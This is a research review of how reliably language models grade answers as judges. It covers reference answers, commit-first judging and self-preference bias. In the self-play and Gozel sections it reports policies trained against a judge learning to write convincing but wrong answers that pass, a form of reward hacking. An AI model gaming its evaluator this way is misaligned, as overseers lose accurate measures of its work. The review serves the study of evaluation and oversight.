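*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts on questions they could and couldn't answer, and then gave the judges the answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 of the questions, with full solutions, and another 40 on mathematics and reasoning came from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' test set. Human experts marked 1,200 answers from six models, and five of those models then served as judges. In one task, the judge saw a correct and a wrong answer to the same question and had to choose the correct one. It had either no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or a reference written by a person.

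The table gives the judges' agreement with the experts, as reported in the paper's first version. The measure is Cohen's *κ*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a *κ* of 0.5 means the judge and the experts agreed 75% of the time.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own | Could answer: human | Couldn't answer: no reference | Couldn't answer: own | Couldn't answer: human |
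|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges did worse on questions they couldn't answer. The exception, Qwen 2.5 7B, was close to chance on both kinds of question. Giving judges their own answer as a reference helped when that answer was right, but when it was wrong, all five agreed with the experts less than they did without a reference, though the margins of error are wide (±0.15 and ±0.17 for GPT-4o). The paper's 2026 revision reports a similar contrast for GPT-4o with its own reference, 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it couldn't.

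A human reference brought GPT-4o and Llama back to 0.80 on questions they couldn't answer. It also let a weak judge overtake a strong one. Over all the pairs, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference scored 0.56 and GPT-4o without any reference scored 0.47. But GPT-4o scored 0.64 with its own answer as the reference, so the small model's advantage disappears if the larger one first writes down a solution. (Whether judges should do this is the subject of the next section.)

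The most important quality of a reference is its correctness. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges' agreement with the experts was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had checked. It was 0.50 with a solution to some other question, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a reference deliberately made wrong. Judges occasionally overruled the wrong reference, but they usually followed it and rejected correct answers. Such errors occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references that came with their MT-Bench questions.

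The experts had the human-written solutions while marking, which may have brought their verdicts closer to those of judges given the same solutions. Three experts marked each answer. They were unanimous on only 54% of answers, and the researchers excluded the 14% without a clear verdict.

Grading takes more than mechanical comparison, even with a good reference answer. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), human experts compared 1,994 answers with reference answers, and their agreement with one another was 0.79 on a similar scale. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a judge on Korean legal questions and reports false rejects of 10.8%, even though the judge had the official answers. Most occurred when the official answer was brief and the model's answer was more specific, because the judge treated the extra detail as a fault. A judge that knew the law might have recognized that the detail was correct,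 so ability can still matter when there is a reference.

### The question or the judge?

The questions a judge can't answer are usually harder than the ones it can. They may have longer solutions, more tempting mistakes or worse answer keys, and any of these could cause errors even for a judge that knew the answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that three models scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Another model's grading differed substantially from the examiners', possibly because the judge's knowledge of the law was weak or because the exam is hard to mark.

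The human references in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment show that judges struggle with difficult questions mostly because they don't know the answer, but not whether a judge that could work out the answer would have done better. Zhou and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they compared different judges on questions of similar difficulty. Better solvers were better judges on the medium questions, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. But better solvers are usually better models in other ways too, and may judge better because they read more carefully.

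Suppose judge A can solve question 1 but not question 2, while judge B can solve question 2 but not question 1. Both mark the same set of correct answers. The invented figures below give the share that each judge accepts under three explanations:

| If acceptance depends on | A on question 1 (can solve) | B on question 1 (can't) | A on question 2 (can't) | B on question 2 (can solve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
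| The question's difficulty | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| The judge's general leniency | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Whether the judge can solve the question | 90% | 60% | 60% | 90% |

The last row is the only one in which each judge does better on the question it can solve. Repeating the comparison with wrong answers would show whether being able to solve a question helps a judge tell right answers from wrong ones or just makes it more lenient. Questions that every judge can solve, or that none can, can't be used for this comparison. The researchers should also estimate solve rates from many separate attempts, since one lucky success would put a question in the wrong group.

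Zhou and colleagues' data would allow this analysis, because each of their 15 models attempted every question 64 times and judged the same answers. Their published results, however, average over questions or over judges. Even with this analysis, training on similar material might explain why a model can both solve a question and recognize its standard answer. An experiment could rule this out by training copies of one judge on randomly chosen topics and comparing their verdicts, much as Kruger and Dunning taught a random half of their students to solve logic puzzles.

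### Checking proofs one step at a time

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, offer evidence that models can check work better than they can produce it. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They marked 58% of the steps correct, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a proper justification or relied on an earlier error.

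Each of the three models then judged its own solutions. On nearly every problem, the model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when writing the solution. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may therefore not need to be as powerful as the policy.

That comparison is a weak test. A judge that accepted every one of its own steps would agree with the experts only on the correct ones, so its judging score would equal its solving score. If six of ten steps are correct, accepting all ten scores 60%, and catching one of the four errors without rejecting a correct step scores 70%. The result shows that the models caught some of their own mistakes, but not that checking takes less ability than solving.

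The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20B judged whole solutions from much larger models with 84% balanced accuracy, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 86% and above Claude Sonnet 4's 78%. But a judge can correctly reject a whole solution for the wrong reason. When prompted to find the first wrong step, gpt-oss-20B scored 46%, though it reached 66% when the researchers worked out the first error from its verdicts on each step. They don't report how many of the problems gpt-oss-20B could solve itself.

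Across the judges, those that were worse at mathematics were generally worse at judging, mainly because they accepted too much. The rates below follow from two summary scores that Pandit and colleagues give for each judge's verdicts on single steps:

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 2.0 | −0.2 |
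| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 38% | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% | 0.9 | −1.7 |

Pandit and colleagues conclude that weaker judges cannot catch errors. The last two columns suggest that leniency also contributes. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted more than twice as many wrong steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its discrimination, or ability to tell good steps from bad ones, was only slightly lower. Most of the difference was in the threshold for accepting a step, which a stricter prompt might change. GPT-4.1 and Llama had much lower discrimination, and no threshold would make them as accurate as GPT-5.

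The researchers also raised gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high, and its score, which combines its accuracy on correct and wrong steps, rose from 61 to 75. The model, questions and solutions stayed the same, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the gain. The extra thinking may have helped the judge solve the problem or follow each step. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

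Weak judges accepted nearly everything here, whereas Zhou and colleagues' judges rejected too many answers when the questions were hard. The form of the answers may explain the difference. A judge that has worked out 1/5 has a reason to reject an answer of 1/3, but 78.5% of the solutions in *Hard2Verify* answer open-ended problems, many of them proofs, where there may be no final result to compare. A judge that can't follow the argument may accept it because nothing looks wrong. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, for example, accepted a general claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved for only one value. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same judges the same problems in two forms, one asking for a final answer and the other for a proof.

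Judges can also reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to score mathematical answers rejected 39.2% of the correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of the wrong ones. The wrong answers were artificial, which may have made them easier to spot. In another test, cited by Gupta and Joshi, a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones.

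### A 2026 judge with the rules in front of it

Most of these judges date from 2024 or 2025, and questions that were hard for them may be easy for newer models. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) included a more recent judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AI agents handled requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and could change bookings and orders. Two people assessed 120 of the conversations and found 55 fully correct and 11 in which the agent had made a change that the company's rules forbade, such as cancelling a booking it should have kept. The judges read the full conversations, with or without the company's written rules.

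| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, without rules | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with rules | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, without rules | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with rules | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without rules | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with rules | 0 | 40 |

The rules made little difference to the weaker judges, but Sol marked nearly every conversation as a failure when it had them. In 53 conversations, including the 11 with forbidden changes, the agent had made a wrong decision about whether or how to change the data. Sol failed 34 of these without the rules and 51 with them. When its verdicts on the 55 correct conversations are included, *d′* is about 1.2 in both cases, so the rules did not make Sol better at telling good conversations from bad ones. They did make it far more severe, raising *c* from −0.2 to 1.2.

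Even without the rules, Sol differed from GPT-4.1 mini mainly in severity. The smaller model's *d′* was about 1.0 and its *c* about −1.6, both rough figures because it marked only one correct conversation as a failure. Sol still agreed more often with the human verdicts on whether the agent had handled the task correctly (an estimated 74% against 60%), because its threshold was closer to neutral while the smaller model passed almost everything. A stronger judge can therefore be more accurate overall while rejecting more good work.

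Some of Sol's 40 false rejects may reflect a different standard. The human assessors ignored missteps that the agent corrected before the end of the conversation, while Sol may have counted them as breaches of the rules. The assessors, one of whom was Im, also often disagreed about whether the agent had followed the rules (*κ* = 0.31 before they settled their differences). GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 also served as agents, so their success rates on these tasks are known. Sol's is unknown because it did not serve as an agent, so it can be compared with the other two only as a generally stronger model, not by solve rate.

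Im compared the judges with a simple program that used one fact from the answer key, whether the agent should have made any change. The program caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed only two of the 55 correct conversations. But it missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions, mostly cases where the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. Its agreement with the human verdicts did not differ significantly from that of Sol without the rules.

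## Judging a shown answer versus solving the question first

In most of the experiments so far, the judge could see the answer while working out its verdict. GPT-4o, for example, read a correct solution to the puzzle about coloured balls, then made its own mistake and rejected the answer. A judge could instead solve the question first and accept only answers that agree with its own, which makes own-answer matching an explicit procedure. This can almost eliminate false accepts, but the judge then rejects every correct answer it could not reach itself.

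### Self-play on school mathematics

Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, compared the two methods on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. (This is not the Zhou who led the work on *Variation in Verification*.) The main model, Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters), served as both policy and judge, an arrangement called self-play. It wrote four answers to each training question as the policy, then accepted or rejected each one as the judge, seeing only the question and that answer, with no reference answer. Training then made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. Zhou checked the results on 1,319 new questions, using an answer key that the model never saw.

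Before the self-play, the judge accepted 72% of the answers, and 21% were correct. Afterwards it accepted 94%, and 20% were correct.

An untrained copy of the judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before the training and 89% of those written after it, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The later wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average and neatly set out, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts.

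The new mistakes also fooled judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The three judges in the last row unanimously accepted 55% of the later wrong answers. That is more than the 47% expected if they had erred independently, because they tended to accept the same ones.

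Qwen3-4B still accepted about 96% of correct answers after the training, but its discrimination, *d′*, fell from 1.4 to 0.5. Discrimination fell because the wrong answers it was grading looked more like correct ones, not because the judge had become less capable.

How far acceptance can outrun accuracy depends on how often the policy is wrong. If *a* is the policy's accuracy, and *H* and *F* are again the shares of correct and wrong answers accepted, then

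acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*F* − *a*(1 − *H*).

The gap can't exceed 1 − *a*, the policy's error rate. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the policy's reasoning mode, which made a gap of about 80 points possible, and the actual gap reached 74. When the policies could reason at length, they got 76 to 88% of the questions right, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Even when a larger gap is possible, the effect doesn't always appear. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose in three of five runs and stayed about the same or fell slightly in the other two.

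### Telling a judge to solve, and making it commit

The judge's basic prompt already instructed it to solve the problem independently. Zhou tried a firmer version, which instructed the judge to work out the solution before scoring and to reject the policy's answer if unsure. In another version, which still showed the policy's answer, the judge had to write "My answer:" followed by its own answer before comparing the two, and could accept only a match. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, calls this commit-first judging. In a final version, the judge solved the question without seeing the policy's answer.

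| What Qwen3-4B had to do as judge, after self-play | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Score the answer | 90.6% |
| Recompute the solution, then score the answer | 71.9% |
| Commit to an answer, then compare | 1.2% |
| Solve the question blind, then compare | 1.0% |

The two middle figures come from a subset of 128 questions, on which the policy gave about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is a single answer. The other two come from the full test. A Llama judge that committed first accepted 3.5% of wrong answers, which suggests that the result wasn't due to chance. The blind judge also accepted 97% of correct answers, so it didn't achieve its low rate by rejecting everything. Its *d′* was about 4.2.

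Zhou also used the blind judge's verdicts as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This more reliable reward kept the policy from learning to fool the judge, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which a number or answer that someone has just seen pulls their own judgement towards it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes the classic demonstration, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. The paper also tested whether judges' scores shift when they see an earlier evaluation of the work. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect in the case where the researchers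 tried them, much as telling Qwen3-4B to recompute did little.

But "anchoring" could mean two things. The shown answer might distort the judge's own solution, or the judge might not solve the problem and just check that the answer looks reasonable. Zhou's results point to the second. When the judge had to write down its own answer with the policy's answer in view, it was still right 97% of the time, so seeing a wrong answer did not distort its calculations much. The basic prompt also listed the score before the explanation and limited the whole reply to 256 tokens (pieces of words), which left little room for working. In the repeat with Gemma, the blind judge could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, so some of the benefit may come from extra thinking and not from independence.

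Judges skip work on other tasks too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined verdicts on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. In at least 89% of the cases where the judge accepted a wrong answer, it had adopted the proposed solution's rule and checked it against the solution's own worked examples, without testing it on the grid in question.

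There is also evidence that seeing answers makes judges worse at solving. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models pick the better of two responses. Even on problems they could solve when asked directly, the models picked the wrong response 15 to 35% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Sun and colleagues attribute these errors to the models solving less well while judging. They trained a small model to solve each problem before comparing the responses, and its average accuracy as a judge rose from 67% to 73%.

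### A limit on false accepts

Whatever causes the false accepts, Zhou derives a limit on how many there can be if the judge works independently. Let *s* be the judge's own answer, reached without any influence from the policy's answer, *p*. The judge accepts only when *s* = *p*. Suppose *p* is wrong. If the judge accepts it, then *s* is the same wrong answer, so the judge has got the question wrong as well. It therefore can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes:

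false-accept rate ≤ 1 − solve rate.

Of the questions that the policy got wrong, Qwen3-4B solved about 93% on its own, so it should accept at most seven of every 100 wrong answers. It accepted about one, because when it also got a question wrong, it usually made a different mistake from the policy.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, give an exact formula for the share of wrong answers a judge accepts in a simplified case. If a question has *k* possible answers and the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the *k* − 1 wrong ones, a judge with solve rate *c* accepts a share (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1) of wrong answers. A judge with a solve rate of 60% therefore accepts 40% of wrong answers to a yes-or-no question, 13% to a question with four options and almost none to an open-ended one. Real models tend to make the same mistakes as each other, which raises the share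 towards its limit of 1 − *c*.

A judge that accepts wrong answers at a rate above the limit can't have been comparing them with an independent solution. After self-play, the judge with the firmer prompt accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, although its limit was about 7%. The choice of questions can't explain the gap, because the limit would have been only about 10% even if all the judge's own failures had fallen on questions that the policy got wrong. The policy's answer must therefore have influenced the verdicts.

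Zhou also uses the excess to calculate the minimum amount of information that passes from the policy's answer to the judge's own. This minimum is 2 × excess², so an excess of 0.65 gives 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits. The calculation assumes that the judge solved each problem and compared answers, as instructed. If it skipped the solving, it had no answer of its own to be influenced, so the figure doesn't apply.

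The test is much less useful with a weak judge. If a judge can solve only 30% of the questions, the limit is 70%, so the judge could approve more than half of all wrong answers just because they look right and still be within the limit.

### The cost in false rejects

The same reasoning gives the cost to correct answers. Suppose *p* is correct and the question has only one correct answer. The judge accepts only when *s* = *p*, which means only when it has solved the question too. So

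false-reject rate = 1 − solve rate,

where the solve rate now covers the questions that the policy got right. This is an exact figure and not an upper limit. A judge's mistake can turn out to be harmless when the policy's answer is wrong, because the two mistakes may differ. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) uses the term "lucky hits" for correct rewards that come from a wrong answer key. When the policy's answer is correct, there is no such luck, and every mistake by the judge becomes a false reject. Chen and colleagues' model gives the same result, with the share of correct answers accepted equal to *c*.

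For example, suppose a judge answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It then grades four policies by comparing their answers with its own:

| Policy | Correct answers | Answers accepted | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answers as the judge | 60 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Right on the judge's 60, with different mistakes on the rest | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Right on the judge's 60 and 20 more, with different mistakes on the rest | 80 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
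| Right on everything | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The last three policies give between 60 and 100 correct answers, yet all score 60. A policy that already gets every question right that the judge gets right could raise its score only by giving the same wrong answers as the judge on the others.

The first policy, which copies the judge, shows why the limit on false accepts must be calculated from the judge's solve rate on the questions the policy gets wrong. The judge can't solve any of those questions, so the limit is 100%, and it accepts all 40 of the policy's wrong answers. An investigator who used the judge's overall solve rate of 60% would expect it to accept at most 40% of them, and might wrongly conclude that the judge had been anchored.

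Whether committing first reduces the total number of mistakes depends on how good the policy is. Suppose that a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones when it scores them directly. When it commits first, it accepts 60% of correct answers, matching its solve rate, and 5% of wrong ones. These are its mistakes on 1,000 answers:

| Policy's accuracy | Scoring directly | Committing first |
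|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 false rejects, 560 false accepts | 80 false rejects, 40 false accepts |
| 90% | 45 false rejects, 70 false accepts | 360 false rejects, 5 false accepts |

Committing to its own answer first cuts the judge's total mistakes from 570 to 120 with the weak policy but raises them from 115 to 365 with the strong one. The two methods do equally well when the policy is 65% accurate. The committing judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones (*d′* of 1.9 against 1.1), so its extra mistakes with the strong policy come from being too strict. It has no threshold to lower, because it only checks whether the shown answer matches its own.

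An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that avoiding false accepts isn't enough. A program repeatedly revised a language model's instructions, and Claude Sonnet decided whether to keep each revision by directly scoring answers to factual questions. It never kept a revision that made the answers worse, but it rejected 44% of those that made them better. The final instructions led to 82.5% correct answers, compared with 87.5% when revisions were accepted at random and 90.8% when the answer key was used to judge them. Each method had only three runs, and the results for Claude Sonnet and random choice overlapped, so the judge may not have been worse than chance.

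### A judge much better than the policy

In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% as a policy, because the policy answered with its reasoning mode turned off. The policy could therefore hardly ever produce a correct answer that the judge couldn't reach, so the blind judge rejected only 3% of correct answers. If the judge could solve 20% of the problems and the policy 93%, the same method would reject most of the policy's correct answers. Zhou notes that the method needs a judge that can solve the task, and did not test it on mathematics with a policy better than its judge.

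In Zhou's programming test, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge selected among them. When the same model judged the programs directly, the share of selected programs it accepted was 59 percentage points higher than the share that passed the real tests. Having it commit to its own solution first raised this gap to 64 points, because its solutions were mostly wrong. But solving first helped a larger judge, Qwen3-8B, whose gap fell from 38 points to 23.

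The small judge became more lenient, although the calculation above implies that a judge with mostly wrong solutions will reject too much. The discrepancy probably comes from how the judge compared programs with its own solutions. Two correct programs can look quite different, so the judge sketched a method and then decided whether the program agreed with it. A judge that compares a program loosely with a wrong sketch can approve a wrong program. The gap was about as large (66 points) when the judge had to write a complete program first, so vague sketches weren't the main problem.

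### Later tests with weaker judges

Two later studies of training against a separate judge leave the question open. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the trained policy overtook its judge, but the judge read each solution before giving its verdict. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) lists having the judge commit to its own answer first among the defences it did not test.

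Gozel did test it, on small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of 12 rounds, and the two with the highest scores became the starting point for the next round. Half of the score came from tests that the selection process could use and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel then ran separate, hidden tests and counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed one or more of them. On two of the four tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start, which left nothing to exploit. The other two had opposite results:

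| Task | Faulty programs with high scores, judge scores directly | Faulty programs with high scores, judge commits first | Judge's recorded solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping number ranges | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 | Correct |
| Reading lengths of time from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 | Wrong |

On the second task, the policy, Sonnet, could write a fully correct program, but its judge, Opus, failed to in three separate attempts. When Opus scored Sonnet's programs directly, both runs ended with programs that passed all the hidden tests. When Opus committed to its own faulty solution first, one run ended with programs that passed 96% of the hidden tests on average. The other got stuck at 67%, exactly the score of Opus's own solution, even though its selection score was 0.99. That run ended much like the copying policy in the 100-question example. Because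 this happened in a single run, Gozel concludes only that a judge's error can become locked in.

Committing to a solution first worked on the first task because Opus's solution happened to be right, which may have been partly luck. The program should merge ranges that touch or overlap, but the faulty version also merged 1–2 with 3–4. When Opus scored the program directly, it quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks. When it attempted the task itself, it succeeded in only one of three attempts, and its failures involved similar misunderstandings of what counts as touching. It may have approved the fault because it shared the misunderstanding rather than because the program swayed it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the task in all three attempts and was fooled by only four of 96 programs when it scored them directly.

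Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges and so has an interest in finding their faults, but has published the test programs and run records. The judge also supplied only half the score and had no exact way to match programs, so this was not a pure test of the false-reject formula.

A few training experiments reward exact matches with an answer that may be wrong, which has the same effect as using a judge that commits to its own answer first. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the answer key was whichever answer the model being trained gave most often. One of the models was a small Qwen model trained on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition, and its most common answer was nearly always wrong. During training, its answers converged until almost all of them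 agreed, and its accuracy fell to zero.

The outcome was better in *SwS* (2025), where the policy was generally stronger than the model that supplied the answers. The researchers generated new mathematics problems in the policy's weak areas and had the other model, which could still be better in some of those areas, write the answer key. The policy improved further. It rarely made the same mistakes as the other model, so when the key was wrong, almost none of the policy's answers matched it. These problems looked too hard, and the researchers' difficulty filter tended to remove them. This kept most of the wrong answers out of training, but the filter would also remove problems that the policy could solve and the other model could not.

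## Does a judge favour itself, answers like its own, or answers it cannot check?

Developers often have a judge choose between two answers, one of which it wrote. A judge that picks its own wrong answer may do so for several reasons. It may recognize its own writing and favour it. It may favour any answer that resembles its own, whoever wrote it, because the wording is familiar or the mistakes are ones it would have made. Or it may be unable to solve the question, in which case its choice is little better than a guess and will often be wrong.

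The remedy depends on why the judge favours certain answers. Using a different judge would remove a bias towards the judge's own writing, but not a bias towards mistakes that many models share. If the original judge could not check the answers, a new one would help only if it could do the task.

### Recognition and preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports that models can partly recognize their own writing and tend to prefer it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by people or other models, and was asked either which was better or which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%, but GPT-4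 preferred its own by a much wider margin.

To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. After 500 examples, both did so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model was at recognizing its summaries, the more it preferred them. They also labelled each summary with its author's name, sometimes swapping the names. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary carried its own name. The labels made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

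This suggests a causal link but doesn't prove one, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. The training taught the models to pick their own summary from a pair, and they may have kept doing so when asked about quality. The weaker judges were also poor at identifying the better summary. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%.

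Another problem is deciding whether a judge's preference for its own answer is deserved. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The paper uses the difference, 0.52, as its measure of bias.

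But people had preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. If they picked the worse answer by mistake in 5% of all pairs, most of those mistakes would go against GPT-4, because its answer was usually the better one. The mistakes against GPT-4 would make up more than a third of the 278 pairs in which people preferred the other answer, and a judge that was always right would then have a "bias" of about 0.36. Part of GPT-4's 0.52 could therefore come from errors in the human votes.

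### When the preference is deserved

Questions with known answers avoid this problem. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming. The researchers measured accuracy only on pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

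Models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers, with correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for knowledge and 0.90 for programming. They also preferred their own answers more often, and those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time.

A judge that usually answers correctly can score well just by voting for itself. If its own answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 pairs and it votes for itself every time without reading anything, 95% of its votes are deserved and its accuracy as a judge is 95%. Only the other five pairs show whether it can recognize a better answer than its own.

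The strong judges did badly on pairs where their own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer in 86% of such pairs in mathematics and 73% in knowledge. Stronger judges were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they generally chose their own answer more often than weaker judges did.

Chen and colleagues conclude that harmful self-preference persists mainly where the judge fails as a solver. That is partly true by definition, since a judge can only prefer its own wrong answer on questions it got wrong. Those are also the questions it is least able to judge, so the 86% could reflect either a bias towards its own answers or an inability to see what was wrong with them. Telling these apart requires knowing how the judge would have treated someone else's wrong answer to the same question.

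### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, ran that comparison. They first split a judge's overall bias into two parts. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is really the better one. Let *e* be the share of its vote that it gives itself in those pairs, where it has earned the vote, and *u* the share it gives itself in the rest, where it has not. The difference between how often it votes for itself and how often it should is

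bias = (1 − *a*)*u* − *a*(1 − *e*).

The first term is unearned credit and the second is unrecognized merit. Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, and it votes for itself in 63 of those 70 and in 15 of the other 30. That is 15 votes of unearned credit and seven of unrecognized merit, so its overall bias is only 8 percentage points, even though it picks the better answer only half the time when its own is worse.

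The researchers therefore concentrated on *u*. Suppose a judge compares its own wrong answer with a correct one and gives its own a 60% chance of being better. The researchers then replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keep the correct one. If the judge gives the substitute a 45% chance, the excess is 15 percentage points. A judge that only failed to tell right from wrong would treat both wrong answers alike, so its excess would be zero. When several other models got the question wrong, they averaged over those models. The researchers call this control the evaluator quality baseline.

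They applied it to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, with 16 models and nine datasets. These are some of the results for the multiple-choice knowledge questions:

| Judge | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
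| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | +12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |

Qwen2.5-3B gave about half of its vote to any wrong answer, whether its own or another model's, as it would if it were guessing. The larger judges were not much better at rejecting other models' wrong answers, but they gave clearly more support to their own wrong answers. So the inability to tell right answers from wrong ones explains most of the self-preference that earlier studies measured in small judges, but only part of it in large ones.

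Across the datasets, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The paper's detailed results show that this is the share removed, although its abstract presents it as the share that remains. The average weights 50 combinations of judge and dataset equally and leaves out four from the news summaries. In some combinations the reduction exceeds 100% because the judge preferred the other models' wrong answers to its own. Across the 50 combinations, judges gave their own inferior answers 39% of the vote on average, about 5 points more than they gave the substitutes. Across all 54, the excess was statistically significant in 28 and zero or negative in 21.

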